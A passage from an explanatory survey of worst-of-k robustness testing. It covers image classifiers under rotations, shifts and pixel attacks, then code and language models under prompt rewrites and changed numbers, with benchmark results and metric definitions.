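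The voting experiments give some indirect evidence about how worst-of-10 models handle angles beyond the training range. The attack and the vote together can turn an image by up to 45°. Engstrom and colleagues trained some networks on rotations of up to 30° and others on rotations of up to 40°, with correspondingly wider shifts.

| Dataset | Change in grid accuracy from voting, trained to 30° | Change in grid accuracy from voting, trained to 40° |
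|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −0.4 points | +0.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | +8.2 points | +10.4 points |
| ImageNet | +3.7 points | +6.0 points |

On all three datasets, voting helped the networks with the wider training range more. One would expect this if worst-of-10 training protected less well just outside its range, but the differences are small and voting also changes the test in other ways.

The fill experiment in particular supports the view that a model becomes robust only to the kinds of change it sampled in training. It also shows that extending the sample can involve little loss of accuracy. Choosing the fill at random during training gave grid accuracies within 3 points of the best model's accuracy for each fill, though the developer has to know in advance that both fills will occur.

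### Robustness to pixels and to rotations

Training against small changes to individual pixels does not make a network robust to rotations and shifts. In the grid tests by Engstrom and colleagues, this training raised accuracy only to 6.02% on CIFAR-10 and lowered it to 1.20% on MNIST.

Separate tests of rotations and shifts show that the MNIST network's weakness came from shifts. Under shifts alone, it scored 34.13%, while the ordinary network scored 89.80%. Under rotations alone, it scored 72.03%, about the same as the ordinary network's 70.98%.

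Protection also fails to carry over from rotations and shifts to small pixel changes. Tramèr and Boneh trained a wide residual network on the worst of ten rotations and shifts of CIFAR-10 images. On 1,000 test images, its grid accuracy was about 83%, well above the roughly 70% of the smaller networks in the other studies. But its accuracy was 0.0% when a gradient search could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, or 1.6% of the full brightness range. An ordinary network also scored 0.0% under this attack, so worst-of-10 training neither created nor reduced the weakness.

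### Whether the two kinds of robustness conflict

Tramèr and Boneh use a simple artificial dataset to prove that robustness to pixel changes can conflict with robustness to rotations and shifts. Each image has a label y of +1 or −1, a strong feature whose value is close to y, and d weak features. Each weak feature is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean yα/√d, where α is a constant.

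With α = 2 and d = 784, a weak feature has a mean of only 0.07 or −0.07 and is nearly useless alone, but the sum of all 784 has the correct sign 98% of the time. A pixel attack that moves every weak feature by 0.14 reverses this evidence and hardly affects the strong feature. A rotation or shift instead leaves the sum of the weak features almost unchanged but moves the strong feature to one of N positions among them, where a model can no longer identify it.

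A model that relies on the strong feature is therefore vulnerable to shifts, and one that relies on the weak features is vulnerable to pixel changes. For any classifier, the average of its error rates under the two attacks is at least

1/2 − O(1/√N)

where the last term shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as N grows. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 49. With many possible positions, then, no classifier can do much better on average than guessing. Tramèr and Boneh caution that real images are far more complicated than this dataset, and their own experiments show a much milder conflict.

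In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020) tested whether robustness to random rotations and shifts conflicts with robustness to pixel changes. They measured consistency under these transformations and the share of predictions that stayed the same under a gradient attack on the pixels. Training with a wider range of rotations made networks more consistent under rotation but less robust to pixel changes, and training against larger pixel changes reduced consistency under rotation. This pattern appeared on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, including in networks with built-in rotation structure.

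Their theorem is less convincing than their experiments. It uses a similar artificial dataset, except that the strong feature stays in place when the rest of the image rotates, and small pixel changes can't flip it. A classifier that uses only this feature is exactly as accurate under rotations and pixel changes as on clean images. Ignoring the weak features may lower its clean accuracy, but it doesn't have to give up one kind of robustness to get the other.

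Training order matters a lot. The table shows networks trained on CIFAR-10. The pixel attack could change each value by up to 8/255, and the last column gives accuracy under one random rotation of up to 180° in either direction.

| Training | Pixel attack | Clean | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack only | 44.88% | 80.08% | 33.07% |
| Pixel attack, then rotations | 0.00% | 85.46% | 83.99% |
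| Rotations, then pixel attack | 45.80% | 81.03% | 33.19% |
| Both at once | 32.79% | 54.60% | 53.69% |
| Both at once, gradually harder | 36.01% | 64.96% | 61.41% |

When Kamath and colleagues trained a network for one kind of robustness and then the other, the second stage erased the robustness gained in the first. A developer who continues training a pixel-robust network on rotated images could therefore lose all the original protection without noticing, because accuracy on clean images goes up.

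Training on rotations and pixel changes at once avoids this but lowers clean accuracy by 25 points. The gradual version starts with rotations of up to 120° and pixel changes of 2/255, and raises both limits each time the learning rate drops. It improved all three figures compared with training on both at full strength, but clean accuracy was still 15 points below that of pixel training alone. Rotations of up to 180° are a very demanding range, and the loss in accuracy for 30° could be much smaller.

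### Training against both attacks

For each training image, Tramèr and Boneh took the worst of ten random combinations of a rotation of up to 30° and a shift of up to 3 pixels. They also ran a separate gradient search on the pixels, then trained on whichever of the two resulting copies had the higher loss. In the table, "both" is the share of images that the model classified correctly under both attacks.

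| Training | MNIST, pixel attack | MNIST, rotations and shifts | MNIST, both | CIFAR-10, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pixel attack | 91.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 8.7% |
| Worst-of-10 | 0.0% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Worse of the two | 89.6% | 85.6% | 83.8% | 65.7% |

Joint training works, with a moderate loss of robustness. On the harder attack, the specialised models scored 91.4% for MNIST and 71.0% for CIFAR-10, which are the best scores one model could get in the "both" column if the two kinds of robustness didn't conflict at all. The joint models fell short by 7.6 and 5.3 points.

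The same images tend to resist both attacks. On MNIST, the joint model correctly classified 85.6% of images under rotations and shifts, and it also classified nearly all of those correctly under the pixel attack. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the change. Their joint CIFAR-10 model reached 100% accuracy on its training images, so its shortfall appears only on new images. They suspect that it memorised the training images because it could not find features that resist both attacks.

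Tilting an image leaves black corners, so a system could send images with black gaps to the network trained on worst-of-10 transformations and the rest to the network trained against pixel changes. Tramèr and Boneh point out that on CIFAR-10 this system would match the best specialised model on each attack, so its average score would look excellent. But it would be useless against an attacker who tilts an image slightly and then alters its pixels, because the tilted image would go to the network with no resistance to pixel changes.

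### Combined attacks

When Engstrom and colleagues applied pixel changes on top of rotations and shifts, the losses in accuracy roughly added up. Their attacker could use the full range of both, so one would expect some extra loss. Tramèr and Boneh tested a more restricted attacker who has to divide a fixed budget. If the attacker uses a fraction β of the allowed rotation and shift, only 1 − β of the allowed pixel change remains. On CIFAR-10, an even split permits rotations of up to 15°, shifts of up to 1.5 pixels and changes of up to 2/255 in pixel values.

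Their attack draws random rotations and shifts within the reduced range, runs a gradient search on the pixels of each transformed image, and keeps the worst result. It uses worst-of-k search for the transformations and a first-order attack for the pixels, which is where each method works best.

Even with the divided budget, the mixture lowered accuracy more than a free choice between the two full attacks did. The accuracy of the jointly trained models fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Mixing two kinds of pixel change, one with a limit on each pixel's change and the other with a limit on the sum of all changes, had much less effect, lowering the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model trained against both from 61.1% to 58.0%.

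The difference arises because halving an attack's budget doesn't always halve its damage. If a model is close to linear near an image, half the pixel change does about half the damage. The damage from a mixture of two pixel attacks is then a weighted average of the damage each does at full budget, so it can't exceed that of the stronger one. Rotations and shifts behave differently. In the artificial dataset, the attacker moves the strong feature to the most harmful of N positions, and the most harmful of 24 is on average nearly as bad as the most harmful of 49. The attacker can therefore give up half the range, lose little damage, and still use half the pixel budget. Tramèr and Boneh prove that for linear classifiers on this dataset, under mild conditions, the mixture is strictly stronger than either attack alone.

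The joint models had trained on rotated copies and on pixel-attacked copies, but never on copies with both changes. A developer could add these combined copies to training, but each added type of attack needs its own search at every training step, so the computation required for joint training grows in proportion to the number of types.

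## Code and language models under repeated random rewrites

The worst-of-k test needs only a random way to change an input and a way to check the output, so it works for text as well as images. The tester renames a variable in a program, adds typing errors to a question or changes the numbers in a problem, rather than rotating a photograph. With text, it is harder to be sure that a reworded task is still the same task. A language model may also give different answers to the same input, unlike an ordinary image classifier.

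### Rewriting programming tasks

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, tested models that write Python functions. The prompt contains the function's name and a docstring, which is a short description of what the function should do. The model writes the function, and software runs it against a set of checks. The rewrites of the prompt fall into four families:

- **Docstring** (ten rewrites): typing errors, random capitals, synonyms, changes of tense, or translation into German and back.
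- **Function name** (six): for example, find_char_long becomes findCharLong.
- **Syntax** (six): turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop, renaming the most-used variable, or inserting dead code, which never runs.
- **Format** (six): extra blank lines, tabs for spaces, or a long line split in two.

For the syntax and format families, the prompt also includes the first half of a correct solution, which gives the tester code to rewrite and makes the task easier.

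The main test used five random versions of each rewrite, except for rewrites that involve no randomness, such as the translation, which have only one. A problem counts as solved for a family only if the model solves every version of every rewrite in that family. For docstrings, the model must solve 38 prompts per problem.

The table shows the results for CodeGen-16B-mono, the largest model in the study, on HumanEval and MBPP, two standard collections of small Python tasks.

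| Family | HumanEval, original | HumanEval, all rewrites | MBPP, original | MBPP, all rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 30.5% | 12.8% | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| Function name | 30.5% | 21.3% | 40.7% | 27.9% |
| Syntax | 54.9% | 15.9% | 57.1% | 3.8% |
| Format | 54.9% | 35.4% | 57.1% | 40.3% |

These scores are out of date because far stronger models have replaced all those in the study, but how the scores were produced still matters to anyone who uses the test.

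Dead code insertion accounts for nearly all of the evidence behind Wang and colleagues' conclusion that code models are most sensitive to changes in syntax. It alone lowered accuracy to 15.9% on HumanEval, the same as the whole family of syntax rewrites, and to 5.5% on MBPP. No other syntax rewrite lowered accuracy below 47.0% on HumanEval or 42.6% on MBPP. The dead code copies nearby statements. In one failure, the prompt ended with a dummy loop and the model added only a blank line, possibly because the loop contained a "return" statement.

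A format score covers ten prompts per problem and a docstring score covers 38, so part of the gap between the two families comes from the number of tries.

### Why s and k pull in opposite directions

The study's main metric is Robust Pass_s@k, where s is the number of random rewrites. This s corresponds to the k in a worst-of-k test, and the test gets harder as it increases. The k in the metric's name comes from pass@k and is the number of attempts, only one of which has to succeed, so a larger k makes the test easier. Allowing several attempts represents a programmer who can choose among several suggestions. *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation* (2023), for example, stops at k = 5 on the assumption that developers mainly use the top five outputs.

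To compute the metric, the tester generates n solutions for each of the s rewrites and groups them into n sets, each with one solution per rewrite. A set succeeds only if all s solutions are correct. The tester then calculates the problem's score by applying the usual pass@k estimator to sets instead of single solutions. If two of ten sets succeed, the score is 20% for k = 1 and 78% for k = 5.

This way of counting is stricter than giving the model k attempts at each rewrite separately. Suppose a model solves each version of a problem 80% of the time. With s = 5, it solves all five rewrites in a set with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, and succeeds on at least one of five sets 86% of the time. If it instead had five attempts at each rewrite and needed one success on each, it would pass 99.8% of the time.

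The main experiments avoided the issue by using one solution per prompt (n = k = 1) and greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next piece of text. The score is then worst-of-s accuracy. In a separate experiment with s from 1 to 10, the losses grew with s but began to level off. Wang and colleagues recommend s = 5 as a compromise between computation and severity.

Two further metrics compare this score with performance on the original prompts. Robust Drop is the share of the original accuracy that the model loses. For docstrings on HumanEval it is (30.5 − 12.8)/30.5, or 58%. A fall from 80% to 40% and a fall from 2% to 1% both give a Robust Drop of 50%, so readers need the original accuracy to interpret it.

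Robust Relative counts the problems whose result changed on at least one rewrite, whether from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For docstring rewrites on HumanEval, it was 35.4% of all problems. Accuracy fell by 17.7 percentage points, so at least 17.7% of problems went from right to wrong and at most 17.7% went the other way. The rewrites may have helped on almost as many problems as they hurt. Many of these problems were probably at the edge of the model's ability, where almost any change to the prompt can change the result.

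Larger models did better on the strict test, and their results also changed more often. From the 2-billion-parameter to the 16-billion-parameter CodeGen model, average Robust Pass rose from 17.4% to 21.7%, and average Robust Relative rose from 27.9% to 35.9%.

Researchers still use the metric. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) applies it with s = 5 and k = 1 to several programming languages, and *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) to a system that translates C programs into Rust. For newer models, *TREAT* (2025) reports average accuracy losses under four kinds of code change that preserve meaning. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 6.5% of its accuracy and Qwen2.5-32B-Coder lost 26.4%. Reasoning models such as GPT-5 were more robust than models that answer directly.

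### Changing the numbers in a problem

A school problem can also come in many versions, with different numbers and different correct answers. *DynaMath* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents 501 mathematics questions as small programs. Each run of a program draws new values, in most cases plots a matching graph or diagram, and computes the new answer. The model has to read the picture and apply the same method each time.

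They generated ten versions of each question, then reported the average accuracy over all 5,010 versions and the worst-of-10 accuracy, which they call worst-case accuracy.

In *Sci-Rho*, Azmi, Hanif and colleagues (2026) applied the same two metrics to newer models, using ten versions of each of 606 templates in five school sciences. The table lists their English-language mathematics results beneath some of the older DynaMath results.

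| Model | Benchmark | Average | All ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | DynaMath | 63.7% | 34.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DynaMath | 64.8% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | DynaMath | 55.1% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Sci-Rho | 90.3% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sci-Rho | 86.2% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Sci-Rho | 85.1% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Sci-Rho | 82.1% | 49.2% |

The table shows that the gap persists in models with high averages, but it can't measure progress between 2024 and 2026 because the two benchmarks contain different problems. If GPT-5.4 had been equally likely to fail on every version, it would have solved all ten for only 36% of the templates. Its failures instead cluster in some templates, as the image classifiers' failures did in some photographs.

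The worst-of-10 score can distinguish models with similar average scores. In chemistry, the two Qwen3.5 models averaged 90.9% and 88.0%, but the smaller one solved all ten versions of 65.7% of the templates and the larger one only 43.1%. Even so, some users of DynaMath use only the average score, as *Simple Vision-Language Math Reasoning via Rendered Text* (2025) does when comparing model designs.

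For comparison, twenty students averaged 77.3% on DynaMath. Zou and colleagues gave them only two versions of each question, so the study doesn't show how often a person would get all ten right. People make slips too, so their score would also be lower if they had to get all ten right.

### The worst of several equivalent prompts

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions in widely used language-model benchmarks. They added typing errors, put extra spaces or quotation marks around the prompt, inserted irrelevant context such as a persona, or paraphrased the question. For each group of rewrites, they found the one that lowered a model's accuracy most on each benchmark, then averaged these losses over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

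| Model | Typing errors and other word changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The figures are percentage points lost. They are much smaller than the losses on ReCode or DynaMath, partly because "worst" here means the worst kind of rewrite for a whole benchmark, not the worst rewrite for each question. Volpi and Murino's single worst chain of image edits is a similar measure. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might do better with more.

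Romanou and colleagues get closer to a per-question measure. They score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then split the variance of the scores into two parts. One part comes from some questions being harder than others, and the other from the model answering the same question correctly under one rewrite and incorrectly under another. They call the second part's share of the total variance the model's brittleness, and it reaches about half for some models.

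Their second part has a simple meaning in a worst-of-k test. If a question has failure probability p over random rewrites, its results vary with variance p(1 − p). The average of p(1 − p) over the questions is exactly the accuracy lost in going from one random rewrite to the worse of two, because

(1 − p) − (1 − p)² = p(1 − p)

For a hypothetical model with 80% average accuracy, the total variance in correctness is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If half of that variance comes from the rewrites, requiring the model to answer two random rewrites correctly lowers its accuracy by 8 points, to 72%.

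### Randomness in the input and in the model

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model may solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next with the same prompt. A worst-of-k test with one run per rewrite cannot show whether a failure comes from this randomness or from the rewrite. The pass^k metric from *τ-bench* instead requires success on all k attempts at the same task.

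Two hypothetical models illustrate how to tell the effects apart. Model C has a 90% chance of solving each wording of each problem on any attempt. Model D always succeeds on 90% of the wordings of each problem and always fails on the other 10%.

| Test | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Five random wordings, one run each | 59% | 59% |
| One random wording, five runs | 59% | 90% |

Only the second test distinguishes Model C from Model D. Model C needs more reliable sampling, perhaps a vote over several runs. Voting would not help Model D, which gives the same wrong result every time on the wordings it fails on.

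Zou and colleagues asked each model the same 501 DynaMath questions five times and counted how often the later answers matched the first. Agreement was 94.1% for GPT-4o, 92.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 98.9% for Qwen2-VL-72B and 99.0% for InternVL2-76B. They had set the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to zero, so a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers.

Random variation can't explain the 27-point gap between Qwen2-VL-72B's average and worst-of-10 scores. About 1.1% of its repeated answers differ, so chance would change at least one of ten answers on at most about 11% of the questions. By the same calculation, chance could play a much larger role in GPT-4o's results.

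More direct evidence comes from questions where a model solved some versions but failed others in the same way on every repeat. These were 21.8% of questions for GPT-4o and 29.9% for Qwen2-VL-72B. One question asks whether |x − a|, whose graph has a sharp corner at x = a, is differentiable at x = 0. GPT-4o kept placing the corner at zero for most non-zero values of a, although the picture showed it elsewhere.

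Repeating the input shows whether errors are stable, but stability does not indicate accuracy. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether four commercial models could tell which way the symbols on an eye chart pointed. Gemini in its fast mode gave consistent answers 96% of the time but was right 43% of the time.

Greedy decoding, as in ReCode, removes most sampling randomness but makes a failure harder to interpret. When a right and a wrong solution are almost equally probable, a trivial edit can change which one the model outputs, much as drawing a new random sample could. The tester can check for this by sampling many solutions for the original prompt and each rewrite. If the success rate is about 50% for every version, the failure comes from the model's uncertainty about the problem, and the wording hardly matters. Romanou and colleagues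 used one run per prompt and acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of wording from sampling randomness, so they treat their estimate of prompt variance as an upper limit.

### Whether a rewrite preserves the task

Rotating a picture of a cat doesn't change its correct label, but changing one word in a coding prompt can change what the function should do. In one ReCode example, the task is to find all the words of at least four characters in a string, and the synonym rewrite replaces "string" with "chain". A person could probably guess the meaning, but a programmer could reasonably ask for clarification.

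Wang and colleagues showed 150 pairs of original and rewritten prompts to five annotators each. For 90% of the pairs, most annotators judged the meaning exactly preserved. As with images, the exceptions affect a worst-case result more than an average. If each rewrite independently had a 10% chance of altering the meaning, a set of five would include at least one altered prompt 41% of the time. The true effect is probably smaller, because many of the altered prompts had changed only slightly and remained solvable. The annotators also rated the rewritten prompts less natural than the originals, mainly because of the typing errors. The rewritten prompts scored 0.75 and 0.80 on the two benchmarks, compared with 0.92 for the originals.

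Brittlebench uses a looser and more practical criterion, which requires that a rewrite keep the correct answer the same and lose no necessary information. A language model judged 100 examples for each combination of benchmark and rewrite, and three experts also checked samples of the riskiest rewrites, such as typing errors and merged words. The rewrites met the criterion in 99.8% of cases. A language model also wrote the paraphrases, and it may have made the questions easier by putting them into standard wording. The small losses in the paraphrase column may therefore understate the effect of human rewording.

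Wu and Liu (2025) show in *AutoEvoEval* that results depend heavily on the choice of rewrites. They applied 22 kinds of edit to multiple-choice questions and averaged the change in accuracy over several models. Plain rewording of the question lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, reversing its logic by 43.8, and replacing the correct option with "None of the above" by 30.7. The last two edits create a new and probably harder question, even when the answer key is updated correctly. Adding related information to the options raised accuracy by 9.3 points, perhaps because it gave hints. A worst-of-k test that drew from all 22 edits would mostly measure the effect of reversing the logic.

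When a problem's numbers are changed, a program computes the correct answer for each version, so nobody has to judge whether the rewrite kept the original meaning. The program can still be faulty. For Sci-Rho, the problem setters checked each other's templates, and a separate team then checked the generated questions, solutions and answers by hand. Versions of a problem can also differ in difficulty. Zou and colleagues attribute 18.9% of the errors they analysed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to calculation, and suggest that the randomly drawn numbers were awkward to work with. The worst of ten versions will often be the one with the most awkward numbers, so a low score may partly reflect weak arithmetic rather than a failure to apply the method consistently.
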